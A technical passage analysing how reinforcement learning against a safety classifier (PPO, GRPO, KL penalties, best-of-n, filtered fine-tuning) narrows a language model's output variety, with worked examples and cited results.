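It also has much less information to work with. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) calculates that the useful information in $k$ scored samples is at most $k$ times the entropy of the reward, which for a yes-or-no label can't exceed $k$ bits. At 75% approval, a label carries 0.81 bits. At 99% it carries 0.08, so eight labels carry less than one bit. A differentiable classifier, by contrast, returns a derivative for every component of every token's embedding. A developer who trains on labels may therefore need many more samples to reach the same policy, and a short run could seem to have avoided mode collapse only because the policy has not changed much yet.

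### PPO: several steps from one batch

Sampling long texts is expensive, and REINFORCE uses each batch for only one step, because after that step the samples no longer come from the current policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed PPO to take several. For each token, PPO computes the ratio $\rho$ of its current probability to its probability when the policy generated it, and maximises

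$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

The advantage $A$ measures how much better the outcome was than a baseline. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest end of the range, and $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2.

Suppose a token had probability 0.30 when the model sampled it, in an approved answer with a positive advantage. The objective rises until the token's probability reaches 0.36, then goes flat. If the answer was instead rejected and the advantage is negative, the objective stops rising once the probability falls to 0.24. Taking the minimum makes the limit one-sided, so if other updates have moved a token's probability the wrong way, the full gradient can still move it back.

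Before the first step on a batch, every ratio is 1 and PPO's gradient is the ordinary policy gradient with a baseline. Later steps on the same batch only approximate that gradient, until a new batch resets the ratios. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

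PPO's clipping restrains the policy relative to its own recent version, while the KL penalty restrains it relative to the base model. Because the recent version is updated throughout training, the policy can move any distance from the base model over enough batches, even with clipping. Clipping therefore doesn't favour varied safe behaviour over repetitive safe behaviour when both get the same score.

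### GRPO: eight responses to one prompt

PPO normally gets its baseline from a value model, a second network that predicts the reward. According to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), this network is typically about as large as the policy, which makes it costly in memory and computation. The paper introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. The advantage of output $i$ is

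$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

and every token in the output gets the same advantage. The original run sampled 64 outputs per question. It took only one step per batch, so its ratios were all 1 and the clipping that GRPO inherits from PPO had nothing to do.

Suppose a developer samples eight responses to a risky prompt and the classifier approves six. The mean reward is $6/8=0.75$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.75\times0.25}=0.433$. Each approved response has an advantage of $(1-0.75)/0.433=+0.58$, and each rejected one $(0-0.75)/0.433=-1.73$. The update raises the log-probability of the approved responses and lowers that of the rejected ones. Because the advantages sum to zero, each of the two rejected responses gets three times as much weight as each of the six approved ones.

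| Approved out of 8 | Advantage of each approved response | Advantage of each rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | none in group |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 0 | none in group | 0 |

Each response's reward contributes to its own baseline, although a baseline must not depend on the sampled output. This only shrinks the expected gradient, to seven-eighths of its size for a group of eight. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect, because the divisor varies between prompts. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that with yes-or-no rewards, REINFORCE maximises the approval rate $p$, while GRPO, for large groups, maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Since $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ increases with $p$, for a sufficiently flexible model both are highest when every output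 is approved. But GRPO weights prompts differently. In the large-group limit, a prompt at 99% approval gets five times the weight of one at 50%, although the paper's formula for groups of eight gives only about 1.4 times.

With a KL penalty, the rescaling matters a little more because it changes the approval rate at which reward and penalty balance. At the optimum, approved outputs still keep the base model's proportions, because those proportions minimize KL divergence at any given approval rate.

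GRPO can amplify small differences between raw scores. Suppose the classifier would approve all eight responses in a group, but scores four of them 0.99 and four 0.95. This group would have no effect if the rewards were labels, but with raw scores the standard deviation is 0.02 and the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if half the group had been unsafe. Dividing by 0.02 multiplies the differences in reward by 50. GRPO applies its KL penalty separately, after this division, so for this group the penalty weight of 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath* acts like one of 0.0008. At a weight that small, the optimum for raw scores has already collapsed. A developer who feeds classifier probabilities into GRPO can therefore have the amplification problem even with a penalty weight that looks reasonable.

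### Groups that give no signal

If all the rewards in a group are equal, the numerator and the standard deviation are both zero. The advantage is then undefined, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows standard practice in setting it to zero. The reward therefore gives no direction, whether the classifier approved the whole group or rejected it. For an approval rate $p$ and independent samples, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, give the probability that a group of $G$ contains both kinds as

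$$P_{\text{mix}}=1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

| Approval rate | Mixed groups, G = 8 | Mixed groups, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 7.7% | 47% |
| 99.9% | 0.8% | 6.2% |

When unsafe outputs are rare, nearly all the computation goes to groups that provide no training signal about safety. A generator as safe as Redwood's filtered story generator would produce a group of eight with both safe and unsafe outputs only once in about 2,500 to 6,250 groups. The update from that group would depend heavily on a single rejected text with an advantage of −2.65. Larger groups help, and so does choosing prompts on which the model still fails fairly often. The DAPO algorithm addresses the problem with dynamic sampling, which discards groups with uniform scores, but *COPO* (2025) objects that this wastes many samples.

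The formula is symmetric, so a prompt with 1% approval yields as few mixed groups as one with 99%. But wholly rejected groups are the more serious problem, because the policy is failing and has found no safe answer to reinforce, while a wholly approved group usually means there is little left to fix. Chen and colleagues trained reasoning models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families on harmful prompts with a yes-or-no safety reward, and found that half of the eight-response groups were entirely unsafe. On Qwen3-4B, ordinary GRPO reduced the rate of harmful responses from 38% to 33% on the HarmBench benchmark but raised it from 8% to 32% on StrongREJECT. Their method, which among other changes also trains on safe reference answers, lowered the two rates to 3% and 0%. Davis and Recht point out that every version of policy gradient needs some good outputs to learn from.

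The same experiments show that variety is not always good. On the hardest prompts, unsafe answers stayed common while their meanings became more diverse. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the entropy bonus, which developers often add to encourage exploration. They argue that once the advantages vanish, nothing steers the bonus toward safe answers, so it spreads probability across the unsafe answers the model already gives.

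Uniform groups are common outside safety training too. In a GRPO run on mathematics problems with groups of eight, *EP-GRPO* (2026) found them in 59% of 16,882 training steps, rising from 54% early in the run to 62% late. In these steps, only the KL penalty acts on the policy. This is expected near the optimum of a penalised run, where small, frequent updates towards the base model balance rare, large updates away from rejected outputs. The balance depends on the penalty having the right gradient, but widely used code often computes that gradient incorrectly.

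### Where the KL penalty goes wrong

The KL penalty can be applied to either the reward or the loss. PPO-style training of language models subtracts it from the reward at each token, then applies the policy gradient to the total. GRPO adds an estimate of the KL divergence to the loss, which software minimises by automatic differentiation. Both look like reasonable ways to implement the same objective.

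The trouble with the second is that the KL divergence depends on the weights in two ways. They affect the log-ratio of policy to base model for each output, and they affect which outputs the policy samples. Automatic differentiation of an estimate from samples captures only the first. The simplest estimate, known as K1, is

$$\text{K1}=\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{a(y\mid x)},$$

where $a$ is the base model. Its average is exactly the KL divergence. But its derivative is $\nabla\log p_\theta$, which averages to zero, by the same identity that makes a baseline harmless. K1 in the loss therefore adds noise and no penalty at all. In the reward, K1 gives the correct gradient, because there the score-function term accounts for the change in sampling.

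GRPO's estimate, known as K3, adds $a/p_\theta-1$ to K1 to reduce variance. The added term averages to zero, but when K3 is differentiated, it is the only part whose gradient has a nonzero average. For whole outputs, that average is the gradient of the forward penalty $\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,p_\theta)$. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* calls this regularisation "completely incidental". Multiplying the added term by any constant leaves the estimate of the divergence correct on average, but multiplies the strength of the penalty by that constant. Implementations that work token by token also ignore how one token affects the divergence at later tokens.

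*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compared the four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems, with $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1.

| Estimate and place | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
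| K3 in the loss | Forward KL for each token | Stable |

"Collapse" here means a sharp drop in accuracy, not mode collapse. Of the two stable options, K1 in the reward gave the better models. At $\beta=0.05$, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. However, the policy trained with the correct gradient had lower entropy than the one trained with K3 in the loss. Lower entropy alone doesn't show a loss of useful variety, but the result gives no reason to expect that fixing the estimator alone will make a policy more varied.

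The size of the problem depends on how far the policy moves. At $\beta=0.001$, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* found almost no difference between the correct gradient and GRPO's when training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, presumably because the policy stayed close to its starting point, where the two directions of KL nearly agree. When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate a much more distant 70-billion-parameter one, GRPO's gradient made little progress. K3 in the loss can also be unstable. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports severe instability in language models that generate text by diffusion, where K3 exponentiates an estimate for the whole sequence and so magnifies errors.

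For a safety label, K3's reversed direction is probably a less serious mistake than putting K1 in the loss, because forward and reverse penalties on whole outputs lead to the same family of optimal policies. With K1 in the loss, a developer can set $\beta=0.1$ and see plausible KL figures in the training log even though the penalty does not move the policy on average. The run then maximises approval alone, and nothing in the objective favours varied safe answers over repetitive ones.

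## Why training narrows onto a few approved outputs

With a yes-or-no label and a KL penalty, the best policy keeps all the variety that the base model had among approved outputs, and policy gradients point toward that policy on average. Yet in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with the answers 1 and 2, nearly every run ended with a single answer. Training can remove this variety in three ways. Ordinary gradient steps favour whichever approved output is already more likely, small samples add noise, and some models can't represent the filtered model.

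### How a small lead grows

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, strip the problem down to its simplest case. They give each output one adjustable number, turn the numbers into probabilities with a softmax, and follow the exact gradient of the expected reward in very small steps. The number for output $i$ then changes at the rate $p_i(r_i-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. The difference between two outputs' numbers is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so

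$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)-p_j\,(r_j-\bar r).$$

The probabilities appear on the right because a policy samples its likely outputs more often, and so reinforces them more often.

Suppose a model produces outputs A, B and C with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and the classifier approves A and B (reward 1) but rejects C (reward 0). The average reward is 0.6, so each approved output is 0.4 above average. A's logit rises at a rate of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and B's at 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The log-ratio of A to B therefore grows at 0.08 per unit of training time, even though the classifier scores them equally.

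For two approved outputs, the right-hand side simplifies to the difference in their probabilities times the share of rejected outputs, which here is 0.2 × 0.4. Growth therefore slows as the policy becomes safer. Solving the equations numerically from this starting point gives the following path.

| Approval rate | Ratio of A to B | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (start) | 2 : 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 3.2 : 1 | 7 |
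| 99% | 8 : 1 | 60 |
| 99.9% | 23 : 1 | 540 |

Sinha and colleagues describe the divergence as exponential, but with equal rewards it is much slower. Late in training, each tenfold cut in the rejected share takes about nine times as long as the previous one and roughly triples the ratio. A would eventually get all the probability if training went on forever. A developer who stops at 99% approval has a policy that favours A by 8 to 1, which is a partial loss of variety.

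GRPO follows the same path at a different speed. With exact gradients and large groups, dividing by the standard deviation scales every output's update on a given prompt by the same factor. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse GRPO with this kind of ordinary gradient and reach the same winner-take-all result, in which the approved mode with the highest initial probability eventually dominates. They also find that under a perfect checker the rejected share falls in inverse proportion to the square of training time, whereas in the example above it falls in inverse proportion to time. GRPO therefore reaches the later rows of the table sooner.

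### The same objective with a different step

Sinha and colleagues write in their abstract that the collapse is "independent of the exploration strategy, entropy regularization, or optimization algorithm". The claim about the optimization algorithm is too strong, because their theorem assumes ordinary gradient steps on the softmax's adjustable numbers. The natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the output distribution rather than the adjustable numbers. In this setting it removes the factor $p_i$, so each number changes at the rate $r_i-\bar r$. The numbers for A and B both rise at 0.4 and the number for C falls at 0.6, so the log-ratio of A to B doesn't change. The policy approaches 0.67 and 0.33 on the two approved outputs, which is the filtered model.

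The natural gradient has a neat connection to the KL penalty. Starting from the base model $a$, and with no penalty at all, the policy after training time $t$ is

$$p_t(y)\propto a(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}.$$

This is the tilted distribution with $\beta=1/t$, so natural-gradient training passes through the optimum for every penalty weight, from heavy to light. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning tends toward nearby solutions, which would be exactly true for this optimiser. The natural gradient therefore preserves variety only when rewards are equal. With raw classifier scores, the policy eventually collapses onto the highest-scoring output, just as the tilted distribution does when $\beta$ is very small.

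Language models are trained without exact natural gradients, and they use the same weights to produce every text instead of having a separate adjustable number for each output. Reinforcing one answer therefore also changes the probability of others. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, measured this effect using correct solutions that Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct wrote to competition mathematics problems. For each pair of solutions, they calculated how much a small step that reinforces one would change the log-probability of the other. The increase was much larger when the two solutions used the same method. When the methods differed, the effect was weak or even negative. It is therefore reasonable to treat A and B as two kinds of answer rather than two exact texts. In safety training, A might be a refusal in any wording and B a careful, useful answer.

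An experiment by Sinha and colleagues shows how one kind of answer can gain an advantage over another. A policy moved through a grid toward two end points with equal rewards, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. Trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus, the policy reached both early in training but ended up going to the first nearly 100% of the time. A bonus that spread probability evenly over all 42 paths would favour the first end point by 5 to 1, so the bonus may have contributed to the imbalance, but it can't explain why the policy almost stopped reaching the second. By analogy, a refusal that a model can word in many ways could displace a useful answer that it can word in only a few.

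### What a KL penalty changes

Sinha and colleagues also write that their equation holds regardless of KL regularisation, provided that the objective is still expected return. But adding a KL penalty changes the objective. Each output's reward becomes $r_i-\beta\log(p_i/a_i)$, where $a_i$ is its probability under the base model, and this falls as the policy makes the output more likely. The gradient is zero only at the tilted distribution, where every output has the same penalised reward. That distribution keeps A and B at 2 to 1. Their theorem therefore doesn't show that a penalised run must collapse, and elsewhere in the paper they say that KL regularisation opposes the collapse but needs careful tuning.

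The example shows why the penalty weight $\beta$ needs tuning. Suppose the policy has reached 0.88 for A, 0.11 for B and 0.01 for C, close to the 99% row of the table. Without a penalty, the log-ratio of A to B is still growing, at 0.0077 per unit of time. With $\beta=0.1$ it shrinks at 0.023, and the policy moves back toward 2 to 1. With $\beta=0.001$ it grows at 0.0074, almost as fast as with no penalty. This smaller penalty overtakes the self-reinforcement only when the rejected share has fallen to about 0.01%, by which time A is more than 50 times as likely as B. Recovery is then slow because the restoring force is proportional to $\beta$. A run with a small penalty can therefore look collapsed throughout training, even though the policy that maximizes its objective is varied.

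Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, use the KL-penalised optimum to explain the loss of variety. They prove that each correct output gains probability in proportion to what it had under the base model, and call this "reinforcement bias". The proof is right, but a proportional gain leaves the ratios between those outputs unchanged, so it can't cause narrowing among approved outputs.

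In practice, penalties appear less reliable than the optimum implies. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen and Phi models on reasoning tasks with five recipes, two of which added a KL penalty or a related Jensen–Shannon penalty to GRPO. In all five, accuracy dropped abruptly after a period of successful training, and separate tests indicated that the models had lost distinct solution strategies. These results show that a penalty does not always prevent such failures, though a sudden fall in accuracy is not the same as mode collapse.

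### Sampling noise as genetic drift

So far the gradients have been exact, but a real run estimates them from a few samples, and the errors don't simply cancel out. Population genetics has a standard model of this, the Wright–Fisher model, in which each generation draws its genes at random from the previous one. Even if two variants of a gene are equally good for survival, their shares wander from generation to generation until one reaches 100% by chance. Biologists call the wandering genetic drift and the end point fixation.

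Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, apply the same mathematics to training, with approved outputs in the role of gene variants and a batch of samples in the role of a generation. For batch size $B$, the probability of output $i$ changes by

$$dp_i=F_i(p)\,dt+\frac{1}{\sqrt B}\Big(\sqrt{p_i}\,dW_i-p_i\sum_k\sqrt{p_k}\,dW_k\Big),$$

where $F_i$ is the change under exact gradients and the $dW$ terms are independent random shocks. The second term gives each probability a variance of $p_i(1-p_i)/B$ per unit of time. If $F_i$ is zero, the chance that two samples from the policy differ shrinks on average by a fraction $1/B$ per unit of time. Larger batches slow the loss but don't stop it.

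If A and B start at 2 to 1 and only drift acts on them, A takes over in two thirds of runs and B in one third, whereas under self-reinforcement with exact gradients, A takes over in every run. Under drift, the ratio averaged over many runs stays at 2 to 1 even though each run collapses onto one output, so an unbiased gradient estimate does not prevent collapse in any single run.

The comparison with genetics probably exaggerates drift late in a GRPO run. When every output is approved, the equation still has a noise term, but GRPO's updates vanish because groups with equal rewards give no signal. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) uses the Pólya urn as a comparison instead. In its classic form, someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. Early draws have lasting effects, but each new ball changes the proportions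 less as the urn fills, so the colours usually settle at a random mixture without any of them disappearing. A GRPO run whose updates vanish as approval rises might likewise settle at an uneven mixture before one output replaces all the others.

### Outputs that drop out of the sample

Small samples affect rare outputs most. A group of eight samples usually misses an output with a probability of 1%, so that output gets no reinforcement of its own, while the approved outputs that do appear become more likely. Lochab and colleagues describe a threshold at a probability of roughly one over the group size, below which an output gets practically no signal and losing that output becomes irreversible.

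An unsampled output can gain probability, although they also argue that it always loses some because the softmax has to make room for the outputs that gained. Suppose approved outputs A and B have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, rejected output C has 0.7, and a GRPO group contains only A and C. The update takes so much probability from C that B rises too. B still falls relative to A, and once approved outputs hold most of the probability, it usually falls in absolute terms as well. Calling this loss "irreversible" is also a little strong, since B gets the same positive advantage as any other approved output whenever it is sampled. As Rad and colleagues note, only an output with a probability of exactly zero can never return.

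The effect is more drastic if a developer collects samples only once. Gai and colleagues study a case where the reward is 1 for correct outputs found in a sample from the base model and 0 for everything else, so an approved output missing from the sample gets no reward. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy reduces that output's probability relative to a sampled approved output by a factor of about 22,000. Outputs with a high base probability are more likely to be sampled, so this selection bias favours them. Unlike the proportional gains, it changes the ratios between approved outputs. Policy gradient methods reduce the problem by sampling again at every step, but they can still easily miss an output that has already become rare.

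### STaR, GRPO and DPO compared

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use their equation to compare three training methods. STaR trains a model on its own outputs that a checker has approved. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains on pairs of outputs, one preferred to the other. The exact-gradient part of their analysis gives the following results for A at 0.4 and B at 0.2.

| Method | Change in the log-ratio of A to B | Predicted result |
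|---|---|---|
| STaR | +0.33, the gap in probability divided by the approved share | The most likely approved output takes over |
| GRPO | 0 | The ratio holds until noise moves it |
| DPO | Negative | Approved outputs become equally likely |

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar predict that GRPO holds the ratio fixed, while Rad and colleagues predict that the early leader wins. Both calculations are right, but the first models training as a natural-gradient flow and the second uses ordinary gradients on the logits. With ordinary gradients and large groups, GRPO would increase the log-ratio in this example at a rate of 0.16.

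The other two rows also depend on modelling choices. If a developer drew unlimited samples, kept the approved ones and fitted a new model to them perfectly, the result would be the filtered model, with A and B still at 2 to 1. Training on approved outputs therefore does not by itself make one output win. The DPO equation here compares the probabilities of the approved outputs directly, which pulls them towards equality. Standard DPO compares each probability with that of a reference model, so the same pull would be towards the reference model's proportions.

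Equal probabilities for individual texts wouldn't necessarily produce varied answers. If a model has a hundred wordings of one refusal and a single useful answer, making all 101 texts equally likely means it refuses about 99% of the time. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar similarly say that DPO evens out probabilities without promoting answers that differ in meaning.

Research finds that a small entropy bonus keeps every probability above zero, so no output is lost completely. When there is also noise, the policy keeps moving instead of settling, but it spends most of its time in regions with high reward and low diversity.

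### An experiment with three approved tokens

Lochab and colleagues tested these ideas in a setting small enough to observe the whole distribution. The policy was a softmax over 20 tokens, of which three were correct. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps without a KL penalty, from three starting points with five random seeds each.

When the three correct tokens started with equal probability, every run ended with one of them dominating. The first token dominated in three runs, and each of the other two dominated in one. Exact gradients would have kept the three tokens equal, because a gap between their probabilities grows only if one already exists, so the initial imbalance must have come from sampling.

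When the correct tokens started with unequal probabilities, the one that started with the most probability also finished with the most in all ten runs. In one set of runs, the tokens started with 41%, 32% and 27% of the approved probability, and their effective number fell from 2.96 to about 1.4. In the other set, they started with 57%, 29% and 14%, and the effective number fell from 2.6 to about 1.2. The approval rate stayed high throughout.

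Drift alone is a poor explanation for those ten wins, because a token with a 41% share would then win all five runs only about 1% of the time. The results fit a combination of the two causes, in which sampling noise creates a lead when none exists and ordinary gradient steps then enlarge it. That combination would also explain the results for the language model that had to answer 1 or 2. Self-reinforcement would account for the many runs that settled on the base model's more likely answer, and noise for those that settled on the other.

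The experiment is close to the mathematics by design, with separate adjustable numbers for each output and no penalty. It therefore shows little about how fast a language model with shared weights would collapse. Lochab and colleagues use it to motivate a modified objective whose optimum spreads probability evenly over correct outputs. Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the output's probability.

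### When the model cannot represent the filtered model

The third cause doesn't require noise or an early lead. Sometimes no setting of the weights produces the filtered model, and training has to settle for something else. To sample from the filtered model one token at a time, a policy needs the probabilities

$$p_*(s_t\mid s_{<t})=a(s_t\mid s_{<t})\,\frac{V(s_{\le t})}{V(s_{<t})},$$

where $s_{<t}$ is the text so far, $s_{\le t}$ is the same text with the new token added, and $V$ is the probability that the base model would finish a given text in a way the classifier approves. The policy therefore has to know, at every token, how each possible choice affects the chance of eventual approval. Always producing one memorised answer is far easier, since it requires only one likely token at each position.

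*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates the problem with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. Of the 27 possible sequences, the checker approves the nine in which the first and last tokens match. The base model chooses its third token based on both earlier ones, and about 35% of its outputs pass. The policy under training is a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it cannot use the first token when choosing the third.

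Because there were so few sequences, Dymetman could calculate every gradient exactly. He started with a bigram model as close to the base model as possible and ran 8,000 steps of gradient ascent on the KL-penalised reward for a range of penalty weights. The base model's entropy was about 3.1, and the filtered model's was about 2.0.

| Penalty weight β | Entropy of the trained policy | Most likely sequences |
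|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 at 37%, the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 at 63%, 111 at 20%, 222 at 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 at 97%, 020 at 1.7%, 010 at 0.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 at 99.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 at 99.6% |

At $\beta=0.01$, nearly all outputs pass the checker and nearly all are the same. The same pattern appeared with eight other randomly generated base models. At $\beta=0.02$, their policies averaged a 99.6% approval rate and an entropy of 0.23.

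The bigram family contained policies much closer to the filtered model than the collapsed policy was. Dymetman measured closeness by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outputs in common. The collapsed policy was 0.67 away from the filtered model, while a direct search found a bigram policy only 0.37 away. However, the bigram policy that minimised the forward KL divergence from the filtered model had an approval rate of only 39%, barely above the base model's 35%. Safety and variety conflict in a model this limited, and a developer who needs safe outputs wouldn't choose this policy just because its approved outputs were varied.

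This conflict makes part of the collapse unavoidable. If a bigram policy has 100% approval, each middle token can follow only one first token, because otherwise the policy would have no information about which first token to match. The policy can therefore produce at most three of the nine approved sequences, one for each middle token.

Maximizing the objective would not reduce three sequences to one. Under the filtered model, 000, 111 and 222 together have about 51% of the probability, and the distance of 0.67 implies about 33% for 000 alone. A policy that kept all three in those proportions would have the same perfect approval rate as one that always produced 000, and its KL divergence from the base model would be about 0.4 nats lower. It would therefore score higher at every positive $\beta$. At $\beta=0.01$, however, the difference is only about 0.004, and gradient ascent didn't find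 the better policy.

It is unclear how much this limitation affects large language models. Dymetman cites proofs that, for some simple checkers, no standard language model can match the filtered model, but a large model can use its earlier tokens and may come close enough in practice. In a milder version of the problem, which could be more common, a model can shift probability between kinds of answer but can't reliably avoid the rejected examples of each kind.

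Suppose the classifier approves every refusal and 95% of careful, useful answers. A policy that could remove just the rejected 5% could keep refusals and useful answers close to their original ratio. But if a policy can only make useful answers more or less common as a group, what matters is the average reward, which is 1 for refusals and 0.95 for useful answers. At the KL-penalised optimum, the odds then shift toward refusals by a factor of $e^{0.05/\beta}$, which is 1.6 at $\beta=0.1$, about 150 at $\beta=0.01$ and about $5\times10^{21}$ at $\beta=0.001$. The reward is still a yes-or-no label, but it behaves like a raw score because the policy can respond only to averages.

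Huang and colleagues prove that a fixed KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty can't prevent a model from concentrating on one strategy if that strategy's reward exceeds the next best by enough relative to $\beta$. Because the theorem requires this gap, it doesn't cover strategies that the classifier approves equally often.

### What exact gradients would change

Larger batches reduce sampling noise and exact gradients would eliminate it, but neither would eliminate self-reinforcement. Dymetman repeated the experiment with a policy that could look at both earlier tokens and so could represent the filtered model perfectly. There was no sampling noise either, yet the policy still collapsed when $\beta$ was small. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate $\beta$ greatly reduced the collapse. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a larger penalty holds the ratio of approved outputs steady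 while the rejected share falls. Self-reinforcement then has little left to act on once the penalty is relaxed.

Self-reinforcement depends on the optimiser. An exact natural gradient avoids it in the softmax setting, but ordinary gradient steps produce it even without noise. The model's limits remain under any optimiser. Backpropagation through the classifier could at best estimate the same gradient with less noise than learning from scores alone, so it would help with drift but not with the other two causes.

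## Training by selecting outputs or by perturbing weights

A developer can also use a classifier's scores to select outputs or weight changes, and neither method requires the classifier to be differentiable. In the first, the system generates several outputs and keeps the ones that pass the classifier, either to show to users or to use as training examples. In the second, it makes random changes to the model's weights and moves the weights towards the changes that scored well.

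### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ outputs from the base model and returns the one with the highest score. With a yes-or-no label, several outputs often tie, and the system picks one of them at random. It returns a rejected output only if the classifier rejects all $n$, so if the base model's approval rate is $A_1$, the chance of returning an approved output is $1-(1-A_1)^n$. At 50% approval and $n=4$, that is $1-0.5^4=93.75\%$.

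Best-of-n with a label multiplies the probability of every approved output by one factor and that of every rejected output by another. This produces exactly a tilted distribution and preserves the base model's proportions among approved outputs. In this example, it matches the optimum of KL-penalised training at $\beta\approx0.37$ without any training.

A graded score changes this. The table uses the earlier example, in which the three approved outputs have base probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18 and the two rejected outputs have 0.25 each. The approved outputs have raw scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.95, and the rejected outputs each have 0.05.

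| n | Approval rate | Approved outputs, label | Approved outputs, raw score | Effective number, raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.10, 0.22, 0.18 | 0.10, 0.22, 0.18 | 2.86 |
| 4 | 93.75% | 0.19, 0.41, 0.34 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.27 | 2.98 |
| 16 | 99.998% | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36 | 0.81, 0.10, 0.08 | 1.83 |
| 64 | nearly 100% | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36 | 0.999, 0.0006, 0.0005 | 1.01 |

With the label, the effective number stays at 2.86 throughout. With the raw score, the output with a score of 0.99 is selected whenever it is in the batch, which happens in 81% of batches of 16. Only the order of the scores matters, so a lead of 0.04 has the same effect as a lead of 0.9. However, an output can't be selected unless it is in the batch, so best-of-$n$ can make an output at most $n$ times as likely as it was under the base model.

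The same limit keeps the KL divergence from the base model small. Suppose no two outputs tie and no single output has much probability. If $u$ is the share of base-model outputs that score lower than a given one, the best of $n$ draws has density $nu^{n-1}$ at $u$, compared with 1 for a single draw. The KL divergence is then

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log(nu^{n-1})\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Researchers often quoted $\log n - (n-1)/n$ as the exact KL divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling from the base model, whatever the model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. The gap can be large when the classifier returns only pass or fail. If half of the base model's samples pass, the true value at $n=4$ is 0.46 nats, compared with a bound of 0.64. At $n=64$ the bound is 3.17, but the true value can't exceed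 0.69, the divergence from keeping only samples that pass. They also show that the best of $n$ samples beats a fresh base-model sample with probability at most $n/(n+1)$, so most of the gain comes from the first few samples.

A small KL divergence can still mean noticeably less variety. If the base model spread its probability evenly over many outputs with distinct scores, the KL divergence would equal the lost entropy. Best-of-16 would then reduce entropy by 1.84 nats, which cuts the effective number of outputs by a factor of about six.

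### Fine-tuning on approved samples

Best-of-n pays for $n$ generations every time someone uses the model. A developer can pay once instead, by sampling from the base model, throwing away the rejected outputs, and training the model to imitate the rest. This is ordinary supervised training, and the classifier only decides which texts enter the dataset. With enough samples, the dataset follows the filtered model $p_*$, and the training loss for a policy $q$ is

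$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_*}[\log q(y)]=H(p_*)+\mathrm{KL}(p_*\,\|\,q).$$

The entropy $H(p_*)$ doesn't depend on the policy, so training minimises the forward KL divergence from the filtered model. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) derive this result as a special case of a more general algorithm, which they extend to divergences between forward and reverse KL.

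Forward KL averages only over approved outputs, so it can stay finite when the policy puts probability on rejected outputs, whereas reverse KL would be infinite. The forward KL loss is infinite if the policy drops one approved output entirely, but it is only $-\log 0.93=0.07$ nats if the policy puts 7% of its probability on rejected outputs and distributes the rest exactly as the filtered model does. This small penalty for rejected outputs explains the low approval rate of the bigram model that best fitted the filtered model in forward KL.

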